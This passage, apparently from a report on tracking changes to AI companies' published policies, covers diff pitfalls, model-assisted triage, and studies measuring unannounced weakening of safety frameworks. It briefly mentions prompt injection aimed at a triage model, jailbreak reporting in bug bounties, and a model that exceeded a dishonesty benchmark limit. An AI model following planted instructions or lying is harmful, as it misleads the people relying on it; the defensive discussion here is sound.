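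Regional variants can also look like revisions. If a company shows one text in Britain and another in Ireland, a tracker that moves its server from London to Dublin will record a change on the day of the move. The volunteer-run generative AI collection made that move in December 2025, so any difference between its last London capture and its first Dublin one needs checking. Fetching the page from both places on the same day usually shows whether the difference is regional. Language settings can have the same effect. The software requests pages in English by default, but until January 2026 a fault affected the language setting of its headless browser.

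The most embarrassing false alarm occurs when a tracker saves an error page or challenge page and reports the policy as deleted. A narrow selector offers some protection because such a page probably lacks the part that the selector names. Extraction then fails, and the tracker records a failure instead of a deletion. The selector `body` doesn't help, since nearly every web page has a body. An old declaration for the social network ASKfm, which Open Terms Archive uses as an example, had that selector. Since June 2025 the software has also checked that the selected part contains text before treating the page as loaded.

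GESIS's system is stricter and accepts a capture only if the page contains the expected content and is not a sign-in screen or bot check. Otherwise it tries once more and, if that fails, marks the run as "degraded" to show that the problem was with the fetch, not a change in the content.

### Missed changes

Every measure against false alarms can also hide a real change. A selector that picks out the main column of a page will miss a new clause in a box beside it. GESIS's system treats a page's return to a recent earlier state as inconsistent loading and does not count it as a new edit. That is normally right, but a company that deleted a promise on Monday and restored it on Wednesday after complaints would produce the same pattern. The deletion would still be in the log, but a reader might not learn that the company had reversed it.

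When matching sentences, Tao and colleagues ignored exact matches wherever they occurred, which prevents a reordered document from producing hundreds of edits. But this method also misses changes in meaning that come from moving a sentence. If a company moves a commitment into a section of recommendations for the whole industry, the company is no longer bound by it, and the program will find no change. An ordinary diff would show a deletion in one place and an addition in another, though someone would still have to notice that the commitment had moved.

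Some changes don't appear in the extracted text. Google DeepMind's file of 28 March 2025 corrected a link, but the extracted text included the note about the correction without the new destination. This was harmless, but if a policy sends readers to another page for the actual rules, a company could replace the rules by changing the link, without altering a visible word. Trackers should keep link addresses in the extracted text, minus any codes in them that change on every visit, and add the linked pages to the list of pages they monitor.

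A tracker can check whether it is missing changes by comparing its diff with the company's own account of a revision. By Zhu's count, Anthropic's redline between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of its scaling policy marks fifteen separate passages, six of them editorial. A tracker with both files should find all of those edits. If its diff omits any, the fault is probably in the extraction and is likely to affect other documents from the same company.

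### Sorting changes with language models

A tracker with a hundred documents can produce more diffs than its staff have time to read, and language models can help sort them. eric-mc2's tracker has Claude rate the significance of each diff. GESIS has a model draft a label of "significant" or "insignificant" for each change, then compares it with the result of a fixed set of rules. If the two disagree, or the model's label contradicts its summary, the system flags the change for closer human review.

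Language models are good at reading policy documents. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 with older, purpose-built programs on ten privacy policies. The models did better in almost every category, with no special training for the task. When they labelled passages using rules for hand annotation, their results were comparable to the rate of agreement between human annotators. Both models are now well behind the best available. However, the study examined the content of single policies, and detecting changes between two versions is a different task.

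An ordinary diff program should do the first pass at finding what changed between two versions. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original document and a copy with parts removed, and asked them to list exactly what was missing. The documents included poems of up to a thousand lines and long sequences of numbers, and the models did poorly. Newer models may well do better, but a diff program finds every deletion in a fraction of a second at almost no cost, so there is little reason to risk a model missing one. Changes are even harder to spot in legal text. *VersionRAG* (2025), which presents a system for answering questions about documents with many versions, points out that amendments to statutes are often tiny edits in very long texts full of near-identical wording. The same is true of changes to safety frameworks and terms of service.

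Once a program has isolated the edits, a model can judge which ones are material. Zhu used Claude for a first pass over 710 commitments, and Claude had to quote the exact text from both versions for each judgement. Zhu's later rounds of checking changed 19 of the materiality judgements, or fewer than 3%. Three fresh runs of the same model agreed closely on materiality, scoring between 0.92 and 0.94 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two other Claude models scored 0.94 and 1.00 against the final judgements on a sample of fifty.

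Agreement was lower on the difficult cases. Zhu had new instances of the model judge the 249 commitments on which any of the runs had differed from the earlier decisions. They matched Zhu's revised judgements on materiality 93% of the time, but alpha was only 0.43 because 93% of these changes were material, so a coder who answered "material" every time would have done about as well. A tracker that reports only the percentage of correct labels can mislead in the same way. If most diffs are trivial, a model that labels them all trivial will score very well but miss every material change.

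Zhu was the only human who judged the changes independently, and all the models came from one company. The models may therefore make the same mistakes, which agreement among them would not reveal. For a tracker, the serious error is labeling a material change as mere rewording, because nobody will look at it again. A model could mislabel an edit like Meta's deletion of "match or" in this way.

The best safeguard is to have a person read every change, as GESIS does. Where that takes too long, someone should regularly read a random sample of the changes the model has dismissed. At one stage Zhu spot-checked 45 of 466 results from the model, had to change one, and accepted the rest without checking them individually. That rate would imply about ten errors in the 466, but with such a small sample the true number could have been as high as fifty. A tracker can make the same calculation for its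 dismissed changes and decide whether the likely number of errors is acceptable.

Another risk of feeding web pages to a model is that a page could contain instructions aimed at the model. eric-mc2 considers this unlikely in legal documents from well-known companies. Limiting the model's permissions is still an easy precaution. It should be able to return a label and an explanation, but not to delete a capture or publish a result.

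## How to tell whether a safety framework changed without notice

A diff of two versions of a safety framework shows what changed, but not whether the company disclosed it. To find that out, a tracker has to compare each material change with the company's own account of what it revised. In September 2026 Zhu published the first systematic attempt to do this, covering all twelve companies that had issued a framework. The study's main measure is the silent revision rate, the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify.

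Zhu collected 43 framework files and some related documents. Most came from the companies' own sites, fourteen from the Internet Archive and one from a gated portal. Five of the twelve companies have only one labelled version, so the results concern the other seven: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver. Zhu traced twelve of these seven companies' nineteen revisions in detail. Another five came with a redline, so their silent revision rate is zero by definition. Zhu did not trace the remaining two, DeepMind's first revision and Anthropic's change from version 2.0 to 2.1.

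### From text to material changes

The first step is to split the older version into commitments, which are statements that bind the company to a practice, whether the verb is "must" or only "may". A present-tense sentence such as "we test our models before release" counts as a firm commitment, because in a policy document it describes a standing practice. Zhu leaves out definitions, descriptions of risks, other people's duties and reports of past tests.

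Next, the tracker looks in the newer version for the passage that governs the same subject as each commitment, even if the company has moved or reworded it. The company may have kept the commitment, strengthened it, weakened it or removed it. It may also have moved it to another document or to a section of non-binding recommendations, so the tracker should check the company's other documents before recording a removal. Finally, the tracker looks for commitments in the newer version that the older one lacked. This process produced 710 records for the twelve revisions. A commitment that lasted through several revisions has a record for each.

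The next step is to decide whether a change is material. Zhu counts a change as material if it alters at least one of six dimensions. Suppose a company promises, "Before releasing any model, we will have outside experts test whether it helps novices make a biological weapon, publish the results, and withhold the model if it doubles their success rate." The table shows an edit to this promise for each dimension.

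| Dimension | Edit to the promise |
|---|---|
| Scope | "any model" becomes "any new flagship model" |
| Threshold or trigger | "doubles" becomes "triples" |
| Actor | "outside experts" becomes "our staff" |
| Strength of obligation | "we will" becomes "we aim to" |
| Scope of disclosure | "publish the results" becomes "publish a summary" |
| Consequence | "withhold the model" becomes "add safeguards" |

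If a company promises to test for dangers "including" four named ones, Zhu treats all four as part of the promise, so dropping one is a material change. Dropping one is not material if the company introduced them with "for example", because the general promise still stands.

### Comparing the changes with the company's account

For each material change, the coder next reads only what the company published about the revision in its changelog, version table, blog post or redline. An employee's remarks on social media don't count. The coder then judges whether someone who read nothing else would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

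A company announced a change if its published account lets readers work out which commitments changed and in which direction. A general statement can be enough. If the company identified the right group of commitments but not the direction, it partly announced the change, as Microsoft did with its vague changelog entry on its update cadence. If the company published an account that didn't identify the right group, the change is silent.

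Partly announced changes could reasonably go on either side of the line, so Zhu calculates two rates:

Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

Lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to 3.0 of its safety framework involved 86 material changes, of which Anthropic announced 28, partly announced 31 and left out 27. The strict rate counts partly announced changes as unannounced, which gives 58/86, or 67%, while the lenient rate counts only the 27 left out entirely, or 31%. Anthropic's account of the revision had these gaps even though it ran to more than 14,000 words.

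Both rates depend on how finely the coder divides the text. If a changelog covers a whole section in one vague line, a coder who splits one commitment in that section into three counts three silent changes instead of one. Zhu therefore repeated the calculation by section, counting a section's changes as announced if the company had announced any of them. The strict rate fell from 64% to 49% and the lenient rate from 30% to 20%. The higher figures apply to someone who relies on one particular commitment, as auditors and journalists usually do.

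### What the revisions contained

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so they have no silent revision rate. The table gives Zhu's results for the other eight.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
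| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The totals are fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 69% for the strict rate, but the rates for single revisions are not. Microsoft's rate of 86% is based on 21 changes and has an interval of 65% to 95%, while the interval for DeepMind's version 3.1 is 31% to 66%. Even the highest and lowest rates in the table have intervals that overlap slightly, so ranking the companies by these rates would be a mistake.

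Companies that described a revision in prose had a strict rate of 70%, against 61% for those that listed changes item by item, but with only eight revisions the gap could easily be chance. The rate tended to be lower when a company listed more items, and the length of its account of the changes mattered less. California's transparency law, which requires companies to justify material changes, took effect in January 2026. The strict rate was 67% for the five revisions after that date and 60% for the three before it, which is too few revisions to judge the law's effect.

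Zhu checked Anthropic's redline between versions 3.0 and 3.1 and found that it marked all five material changes, though a redline doesn't separate material edits from trivial ones. A reader who relied on Anthropic's changelog and version history instead would have missed two of the five by the strict standard. Zhu argues from this that the law should require companies to list every material change. For two of the five changes, Anthropic also didn't state in anything it published whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker.

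Zhu also recorded the direction of change, this time including xAI. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Zhu counted a change as weakening if it tightened one part of a commitment and loosened another. Without those mixed cases, the share is 70%.

The finding that 75% of changes were weakenings is easy to misquote because it excludes 173 new commitments. If all of those counted as strengthenings, weakenings would make up just under half of all material changes, though that would be too generous because a new commitment may promise very little. Still, the 75% figure does not reflect additions such as those in Meta's 2026 revision, which weakened 11 commitments and added 57.

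Companies disclosed weakenings less fully than strengthenings. By the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 62% of new commitments (94 of 151) and 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). The gap was widest in DeepMind's version 3.1, for which the company fully announced eight of ten strengthenings but none of the six weakenings.

These counts also show that silent revisions don't always weaken a policy. Of the 252 changes that were silent by the strict standard, 130 were weakenings. The other 122 were stronger or new commitments that companies could have taken credit for but mentioned only vaguely or not at all. A tracker that reports a high rate of silent revision should also break it down by direction.

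### Some passages before and after

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their deployment, whenever scaling outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Under version 2.0, if Anthropic could not immediately put the required safeguards in place, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could approve interim measures if these gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account. Version 2.2 still contained a narrower promise to pause training, and Anthropic explained at length why it dropped that promise in version 3.0.

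Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Version 2.0 set it at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The new wording drops both the example of a doubling and the fixed baseline, which makes it harder for an outsider to argue that a model has crossed the threshold. The same sentence used to cover a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, and now covers only one that "has been used". DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, and Zhu coded the change as partly announced.

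In its beta framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases". In version 2, only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation remained. None of the twelve numbered items in OpenAI's published changelog mentioned the change.

xAI's framework of December 2025 still contained the MASK limit on lying that Grok Code Fast 1 had exceeded that August. In June 2026 xAI replaced the limit with a general statement that it applies acceptance criteria to each risk it identifies. It gave no account of the revision, so a reader who arrived in July would not have known that the company once had a numerical limit on dishonesty.

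Some large retreats were easy to see. Under its older framework, Meta would not release a model whose evaluations put it at the "high" risk threshold. The newer one lets Meta release such a model if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta stated in its changelog that the measure had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

### How far to trust the numbers

The coders may have been biased. Zhu, the only human coder, also designed the rules and had a hypothesis about the answer. The other coders were all Claude models, and Anthropic, which develops Claude, wrote two of the eight revisions in the table.

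The main finding doesn't depend on how Claude treated its maker's documents, because without Anthropic's two revisions, the strict rate for the remaining six is 66% and the lenient rate is 35%. Anthropic's own rates are a little better, at 62% and 24%, but the study doesn't show whether Anthropic disclosed more or Claude read its accounts more generously. The coding of direction doesn't appear to favor Anthropic, which accounts for 103 of the 230 weakenings. A person, or a model from another company, could easily settle the question by recoding the Anthropic records with the materials Zhu has released.

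The coding is least reliable in separating announced changes from partly announced ones. The coders agreed closely on whether a change was material, but less on whether the company had announced it. On the second question, the two other Claude models had Krippendorff's alphas of only 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's decisions, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over partial announcements. When the only choice was between silent and not silent, the models matched Zhu's decisions 94% of the time.

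Two cases show why the line is hard to draw. Zhu first accepted Microsoft's entry on its update cadence as a full announcement, and changed this to partial only after three fresh runs of the model disagreed. The second case involved a sentence in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, "In the security context, we will delete model weights", which was missing from version 3.0. Anthropic's post announced that it was restructuring its unilateral commitments in general but did not mention this one. Zhu first coded the removal as partly announced, then as announced. Many readers would say that someone who read only the post would not have known that the promise to delete weights was gone. If they are right, the strict rate is slightly too low.

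Decisions like these lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 32% when Zhu re-examined the disputed records, and a further review lowered it to 30%. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, because most of the reclassified records moved from silent to partly announced, and the strict rate counts both. The corrections made the companies look better, which counts in Zhu's favour because Zhu had set out to measure their silence. But after falling 23 points, the lenient rate could change again in another review, so the strict rate is safer to cite, with a note that it includes partial announcements.

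The difference between weakenings and strengthenings also depends on the standard used. Under the lenient standard it almost disappears, since companies left 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings out of their accounts altogether. The gap under the strict standard comes from partial announcements, which make up 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings. Companies were more likely to mention a weakening without making clear that it was one.

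Zhu's test of the strict gap gives a p-value of 0.022, but it treats every change as independent, even though all the changes in one revision share a changelog and probably its author. In seven of the eight revisions, weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings. This is better evidence, but some of the comparisons are weak because OpenAI's revision contained only two strengthenings and the gap in Anthropic's version 3.0 was two percentage points.

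The 64% also has no baseline, because nobody has calculated a silent revision rate for other documents, such as aviation safety manuals or banks' risk policies. A rate of about two-thirds may be normal for any long document with a short changelog.

A tracker applying the method to a new revision can avoid some of these problems by having two people decide separately whether the company announced each change, and quote the words in the company's account that support each decision. If the tracker publishes the counts for all three categories, readers who disagree with how it treats partial announcements can recalculate the rate themselves.

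### Two other studies of weakened commitments

Before Zhu, the closest look at revisions came from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, which develops AI for businesses, to 34% for Anthropic. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the work, so the researchers could compare old and new scores.

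xAI's draft of February 2025 had committed it to having external red teams, outside experts who try to defeat a system's protections, test its safeguards. By August it promised only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. In February it had undertaken to notify law enforcement immediately in some situations, and in August it wrote "we may notify". The researchers lowered xAI's scores on outside verification, escalation and information sharing.

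Stelling and colleagues found that version 2.0 of DeepMind's framework named three internal councils with a role in oversight, while version 3.0 referred to an "appropriate governance function". A promise that the safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" became "may be updated if deemed necessary". DeepMind also added a provision allowing it to consider how much risk its model would add to the risk competitors' models already posed.

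Zhu counted changes in both directions for the same two revisions. xAI weakened 17 commitments, strengthened 10 and added 7. DeepMind weakened 17, strengthened 7 and added 8. Stelling and colleagues list only changes that lowered a score, so someone who read their tables alone would conclude that both companies had only weakened their commitments. The two studies don't contradict each other, but they aren't fully independent, because Zhu used several of the SaferAI examples to calibrate the coding.

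In an updated text, Stelling and colleagues cite version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework as a revision that came with extensive public reasoning, and as proof that companies can be more open about their changes. By Zhu's strict standard, Anthropic failed to identify two-thirds of the changes in that same revision. Both descriptions are accurate, because Anthropic explained why it was changing its approach, but readers still had to compare the two versions to find out which promises had been dropped.

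A third study, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), reached a much larger audience. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. On 7 July 2026 the American public-radio programme Here & Now covered the study, reporting that leading AI companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols" (WBUR, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, 2026).

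For this edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies, using evidence on 37 indicators gathered up to 3 June. The evidence came from public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the companies answered. The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do.

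That conclusion concerns what the companies now promise. None of the 37 indicators measures whether a company gave notice when it changed its framework. The word "quietly" is WBUR's, and it is wrong for several of the best-known retreats. Anthropic explained why it dropped its pause commitment, and Meta listed its new rule for high-risk models. OpenAI disclosed in its changelog that it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. The word fits DeepMind better because, by Zhu's count, the company fully announced none of the 17 weakenings in version 3.0 of its framework.

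The index is a set of expert grades, so its results depend on which experts are chosen. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share those concerns. SaferAI also supplied evidence for the index's section on safety frameworks. When all three studies report that companies have weakened their commitments, they are therefore partly relying on the same passages. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than three separate investigations would be, but the overlap doesn't make the finding wrong, and anyone can check the public passages.

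The grades are a poor guide to change because a company can weaken a detailed framework considerably and still have the best one. Anthropic received a B-minus for its framework, the highest grade of the nine, even though one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

### Why changes go unmentioned

Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. The first is structural secrecy, a term Diane Vaughan used in her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In a large organisation, work is so divided that nobody sees the whole. Whoever writes a changelog may therefore not know what colleagues changed elsewhere in the document. Omissions of this kind should be patchy, but they should affect good and bad changes alike.

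The other explanation is decoupling, in which an organisation maintains an impressive formal structure for outsiders but doesn't follow it in practice. It would advertise new commitments and say less about the ones it had loosened. Zhu thinks the strict results fit decoupling better, because weakenings went unannounced more often, but does not infer that anyone meant to conceal them. The people who write changelogs may simply be keen on the new measures they worked on.

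The lenient results complicate this, because companies left weakenings out altogether only slightly more often than strengthenings. If they were keeping quiet about weakenings, we would expect a larger difference. A habit of summarizing changes in positive terms could produce the same pattern. Suppose a company tightens six security rules, loosens three, and writes that it has "strengthened" them. Under Zhu's rules, the six count as announced because the stated direction is right, and the three count as only partly announced. The person who wrote the summary might not have known about the three. DeepMind's "sharpened" may have come from the same habit, or someone may have chosen the word carefully. We can't tell which from the published record, although the drafts and emails behind a changelog would probably show it.

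A company may also have innocent reasons for weakening a commitment. Stelling and colleagues note that it may have learned that its original promise was badly designed, or may have simplified its public document while its internal practice stayed the same or improved. They complain that without an explanation, outsiders can't tell these cases from a real lowering of standards.

When companies explain a change, they mostly cite competition, regulation or a better understanding of the risks. Anthropic wrote that it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable", and that it preferred to restructure its policy before its models reached the higher capability levels. Microsoft cited its regulatory obligations. Naver had planned to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold. It said it was replacing this single test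 of performance with separate criteria for context, use and impact.

The argument from competition has some force. Stelling and colleagues cite a warning from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. But if companies all measure themselves against each other, they risk treating one company's lower standard as a reason to lower their own.

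Reasons of this sort usually apply to a revision as a whole. Anthropic's case for realistic commitments explains why it gave up the promise to pause, but not why version 3.0 also dropped a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic could have kept that promise whatever its competitors did, and Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account.

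## What the records show about model documentation and usage terms

Zhu compared changes with companies' own accounts only for safety frameworks. Two studies from 2025 traced the history of privacy policies and the rules for reporting security flaws. They recorded what changed and when, but not whether the company had announced the changes, so neither gives a rate to compare with Zhu's.

### Privacy policies

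Tao and colleagues tracked the privacy policies of nine AI companies up to August 2025. They kept only the earliest copy of each distinct text in the Internet Archive's captures, which left 22 versions for OpenAI, going back to February 2021, and 13 for Anthropic, but only one for ByteDance. They excluded Google's and Meta's main policies, which cover each company's whole business, and collected only those companies' separate documents on AI.

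The researchers sorted the edits by subject, using an older scheme for website policies that they extended with a category for the use of data to train models. Companies made the most edits to the passages on what user data they collect and what they do with it. They also often changed the sections for particular places and groups, such as Californians and children.

Some of these edits reversed a policy's meaning. Until December 2023, Mistral stated in its policy that it "does not collect private or customer data". Around the time of a product launch, the company replaced this with a description of the data it did collect. Others changed a single word. Mistral had promised to use "best practices" to filter personal information out of its data, and later promised only "good practices". OpenAI deleted "may" from "we may aggregate" in its European policy, which made the statement firmer, and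 then put the word back.

Companies tended to revise their policies when they released a product, and more slowly after a regulator acted. OpenAI added an explanation of its legal grounds for using personal data a month after Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023. xAI added a section for Europeans nearly three months after the Irish regulator went to court over the use of their data to train Grok. Tao and colleagues rightly treat these patterns as correlations, since they had only eighteen events to match against the policies of several busy companies. They also dated each edit by when the page was captured, so some edits may have happened earlier.

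Companies increasingly move material out of the main policy. In February 2025 xAI put European privacy rights in a separate addendum, and Mistral moved its information on outside service providers to another part of its site. A tracker that followed only the main policy would have recorded both moves as deletions.

The number of edits is a poor guide to their importance. The newest Anthropic policy in the study dates from May 2025, so the study doesn't include a much bigger change that August. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reported for Open Terms Archive that Anthropic could now train models on users' conversations unless they opted out, whereas previously it had done so only if they opted in. Most people never change a default setting, so this one edit probably affected more users than hundreds of the others.

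### Policies on reporting security flaws

Many companies publish a policy on which security flaws outside researchers should report and how. Some offer payment, and some promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. Piao, Li and Woods looked for such policies at 264 companies that sell AI products (*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, 2025). They found that 36% had no public channel for reports and only 48 mentioned flaws specific to AI.

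For those 48, the researchers gathered older versions from the Internet Archive and from the changelogs that bug-bounty platforms keep, then used a script to mark the sections that had changed. Two companies had no archived pages, so the researchers used their public announcements instead. They found 205 changes concerning AI, made by 46 companies between 2018 and 2025. More than half altered which products or flaws the policy covered, with 38% of all changes dealing with what could be reported and 19% with what could not. The number of companies making changes rose from seven in 2023 to at least twenty in 2024. Microsoft revised its policy most often.

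These edits matter to researchers because coverage varies widely. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules, but only three accepted reports of them. OpenAI and others gave reasons for excluding some kinds of flaw, such as being unable to fix them directly.

The history probably makes companies look more welcoming than they were. Piao and colleagues traced only companies whose current policies mention AI, so a company that began accepting AI reports in 2023 and dropped the subject a year later would not appear. They also used keywords to find changes about AI, so the count would leave out a company weakening its general promise not to sue researchers.

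According to the study, Asana, which makes work-management software, was accepting reports of prompt injection in June 2020. That date also needs checking, because the term, which means slipping instructions into the text a model reads, came into use only in 2022. The date may belong to an earlier version of the page.

### Usage policies and terms of service

Anthropic keeps old versions of its usage policy online, which makes it one of the easier companies to check. However, its site has two archived copies of the *Usage Policy* (2024) at different addresses, both labelled "Effective June 6, 2024". One copy has an extra paragraph that allows the company to agree different restrictions with certain government customers. Rijo's version history lists one policy from 6 June 2024 and another from 26 June, so the copy with the extra paragraph is probably the later policy with the wrong date on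 it. That would be a clerical error, but the paragraph is a material change, and a citation that identifies the policy only by its date could refer to either text.

The table follows three of Anthropic's rules through later revisions.

| Rule | From June 2024 | From September 2025 | From November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning | Banned | Allowed, unless deceptive, disruptive or involving voter targeting | Blanket ban on personalised targeting dropped |
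| When Anthropic may act against a user | "If we learn that you have violated" the policy | The same | "If we suspect that you may have violated" the policy |
| Automatically generated content for publication | High-risk, with human review and disclosure | The same | No longer on the high-risk list |

Anthropic announced both revisions about a month ahead. Its *Usage policy update* (2025), dated 15 August, summarised "some of the changes" due in September. The Verge compared the old and new policies in *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape* (2025) and found a change that the post had not highlighted. The old policy banned weapons "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life", and the new one also named some of the most dangerous kinds. This is not a clear case of silent revision, because the old ban already covered such weapons, so naming them may not have changed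 what users could do, and Anthropic had not claimed that its list was complete.

A change that Anthropic did announce may have mattered more. The company wrote that it was "clarifying" that its rules for high-risk uses applied to output for consumers, not to dealings between businesses. But the June 2024 text had required human review of advice "provided to consumers or the general public, or decisions made about an individual". If a recruitment agency uses Claude to screen applicants for an employer, the old wording seems to require a qualified person to review the result, but the announcement suggests that the new rule might not. A tracker should therefore compare the old and new texts before accepting that a change is only a clarification.

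Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update*, published on 8 October 2026, also describes most of the new changes as clarifications. The older text partly supports this for the section on deceptive campaigns. Anthropic already banned fake reviews in June 2024, though Rijo presents the ban as new. Anthropic says it combined rules from four sections into one. A diff of such a reorganisation shows a long new passage and several deletions, even where the rules stay the same.

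The change to enforcement is harder to call a clarification. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, lets the company suspend or terminate access on suspicion of a violation alone. It also adds warnings to the possible responses, so some users may get milder treatment than before.

xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXSI, updated its consumer terms on 12 October 2026. ConductAtlas logged the change under 16 October in *Recent policy changes* (2026), and its one-line summary said that the company had added "mandatory Texas arbitration". SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) in fact send disputes to a court in one of two Texas counties, with arbitration only if that clause proves unenforceable. ConductAtlas's longer explanation, just below the summary, correctly refers to courts. Someone who read only the summary would come away with the wrong idea of where a user could bring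 a case.

ConductAtlas also reported that the transfer of data from a user's X login, previously optional, became automatic under the new terms. SpaceXSI links to the previous terms, dated 11 September, so anyone can check this by comparing the two versions. A tracker's summary is useful mainly for finding the company's text, which is the source to quote. ConductAtlas's feed includes the claim that most platforms don't announce their changes, but few of its entries record whether the company gave notice, so readers can't test the claim there.

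News reports can conflict as well. Bot Mutiny, relaying The Verge, reported that Meta removed the disputed sentence on scraping from its commercial terms on Saturday 17 October. But *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again* (Heer, 2026) quotes Nieman Lab's account, in which Meta published the revision on Friday afternoon. By that account, Meta dropped the word "train" and limited the permitted uses to "advertising and business products", which suggests that it narrowed the sentence instead of deleting it. Captures from before and after that weekend would settle the wording, but dating the edit would take captures from both Friday and Saturday.

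Meta then changed course again and postponed the new terms indefinitely, as Tameez (2026) reported on 5 November in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*. Companies can help trackers by putting both the publication date and the effective date on the document. Anthropic did so with its privacy policy, and the text that ConductAtlas saved gives 8 June 2026 as the publication date and 8 July as the effective date.

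### Model cards and system cards

Edits to model cards are harder to judge than edits to safety frameworks, because a company mostly uses a card to report what it found when it tested one model, rather than to set out what it will do. Suppose a card gives a model's refusal rate for dangerous requests as 97%, and a month later the figure is 94%. The company may have fixed a typing error or rerun a faulty test, in which case the edit makes the card more accurate. Or it may have updated the model without renaming it and tested it again, in which case both figures could be right but describe different models.

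It makes more sense to call an edit to a card material if it affects a reader's view of whether the company kept its promises. The usual test is whether a commitment has changed, which doesn't work well here because most statements in a card aren't commitments. Under xAI's former 50% limit on the MASK test of lying, for example, correcting a score from 52% to 48% would have turned a breach into compliance, but correcting one from 72% to 68% would not, because both scores are over the limit.

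The dates of a release and its model card may not be enough to establish that the card was late, because the company and its critics may disagree about which model a product was running, as Google and Gallagher did over Deep Think. If Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, as Google said, the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro wasn't late for it. Only evidence about the model itself could settle the disagreement.

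A tracker of model cards should save the exact model identifier with each capture, plus any note the company gives about a correction. It should also save the release announcement, because product names often stay the same when the underlying model changes. For cards in a code repository, the edit history may include the developer's reason for each change.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, is easier to track than a system card. It applies across models, and OpenAI publishes dated versions, so a reader can compare the instructions in force on different dates.

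OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026, which makes an ordinary diff much less useful because a reader can easily overlook a deleted rule among passages that have only moved. Tao and colleagues filtered out the moved passages by matching identical sentences, but this method would miss a sentence that OpenAI had moved from a list of firm rules to a list of defaults that users can change.

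Zhu's method of tracing each commitment from one version to the next suits this job better. Anyone comparing versions of the Model Spec should also note who can override each instruction. They should read OpenAI's explanation of the revision only afterwards, since reading it first could lead them to look only for the changes OpenAI chose to mention.

OpenAI hosts the dated versions itself, so a tracker should still keep its own copies.

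### Changes in practice that leave the text alone

Even a perfect record of a company's documents can't show whether its products follow them. A company can retrain a model or adjust a filter without changing its policy, and the tracker will correctly report no change.

Researchers can detect such changes by repeatedly giving a model the same requests and recording which ones it refuses. Dai, Lurie and colleagues built a system called AI Watchman to do this and described it in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). They chose 421 topics, most from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects and twenty from research on censorship in China. They then collected 3,121 texts on these topics from Wikipedia, assuming that neutral encyclopedia articles would give a model little reason to refuse beyond the subject itself.

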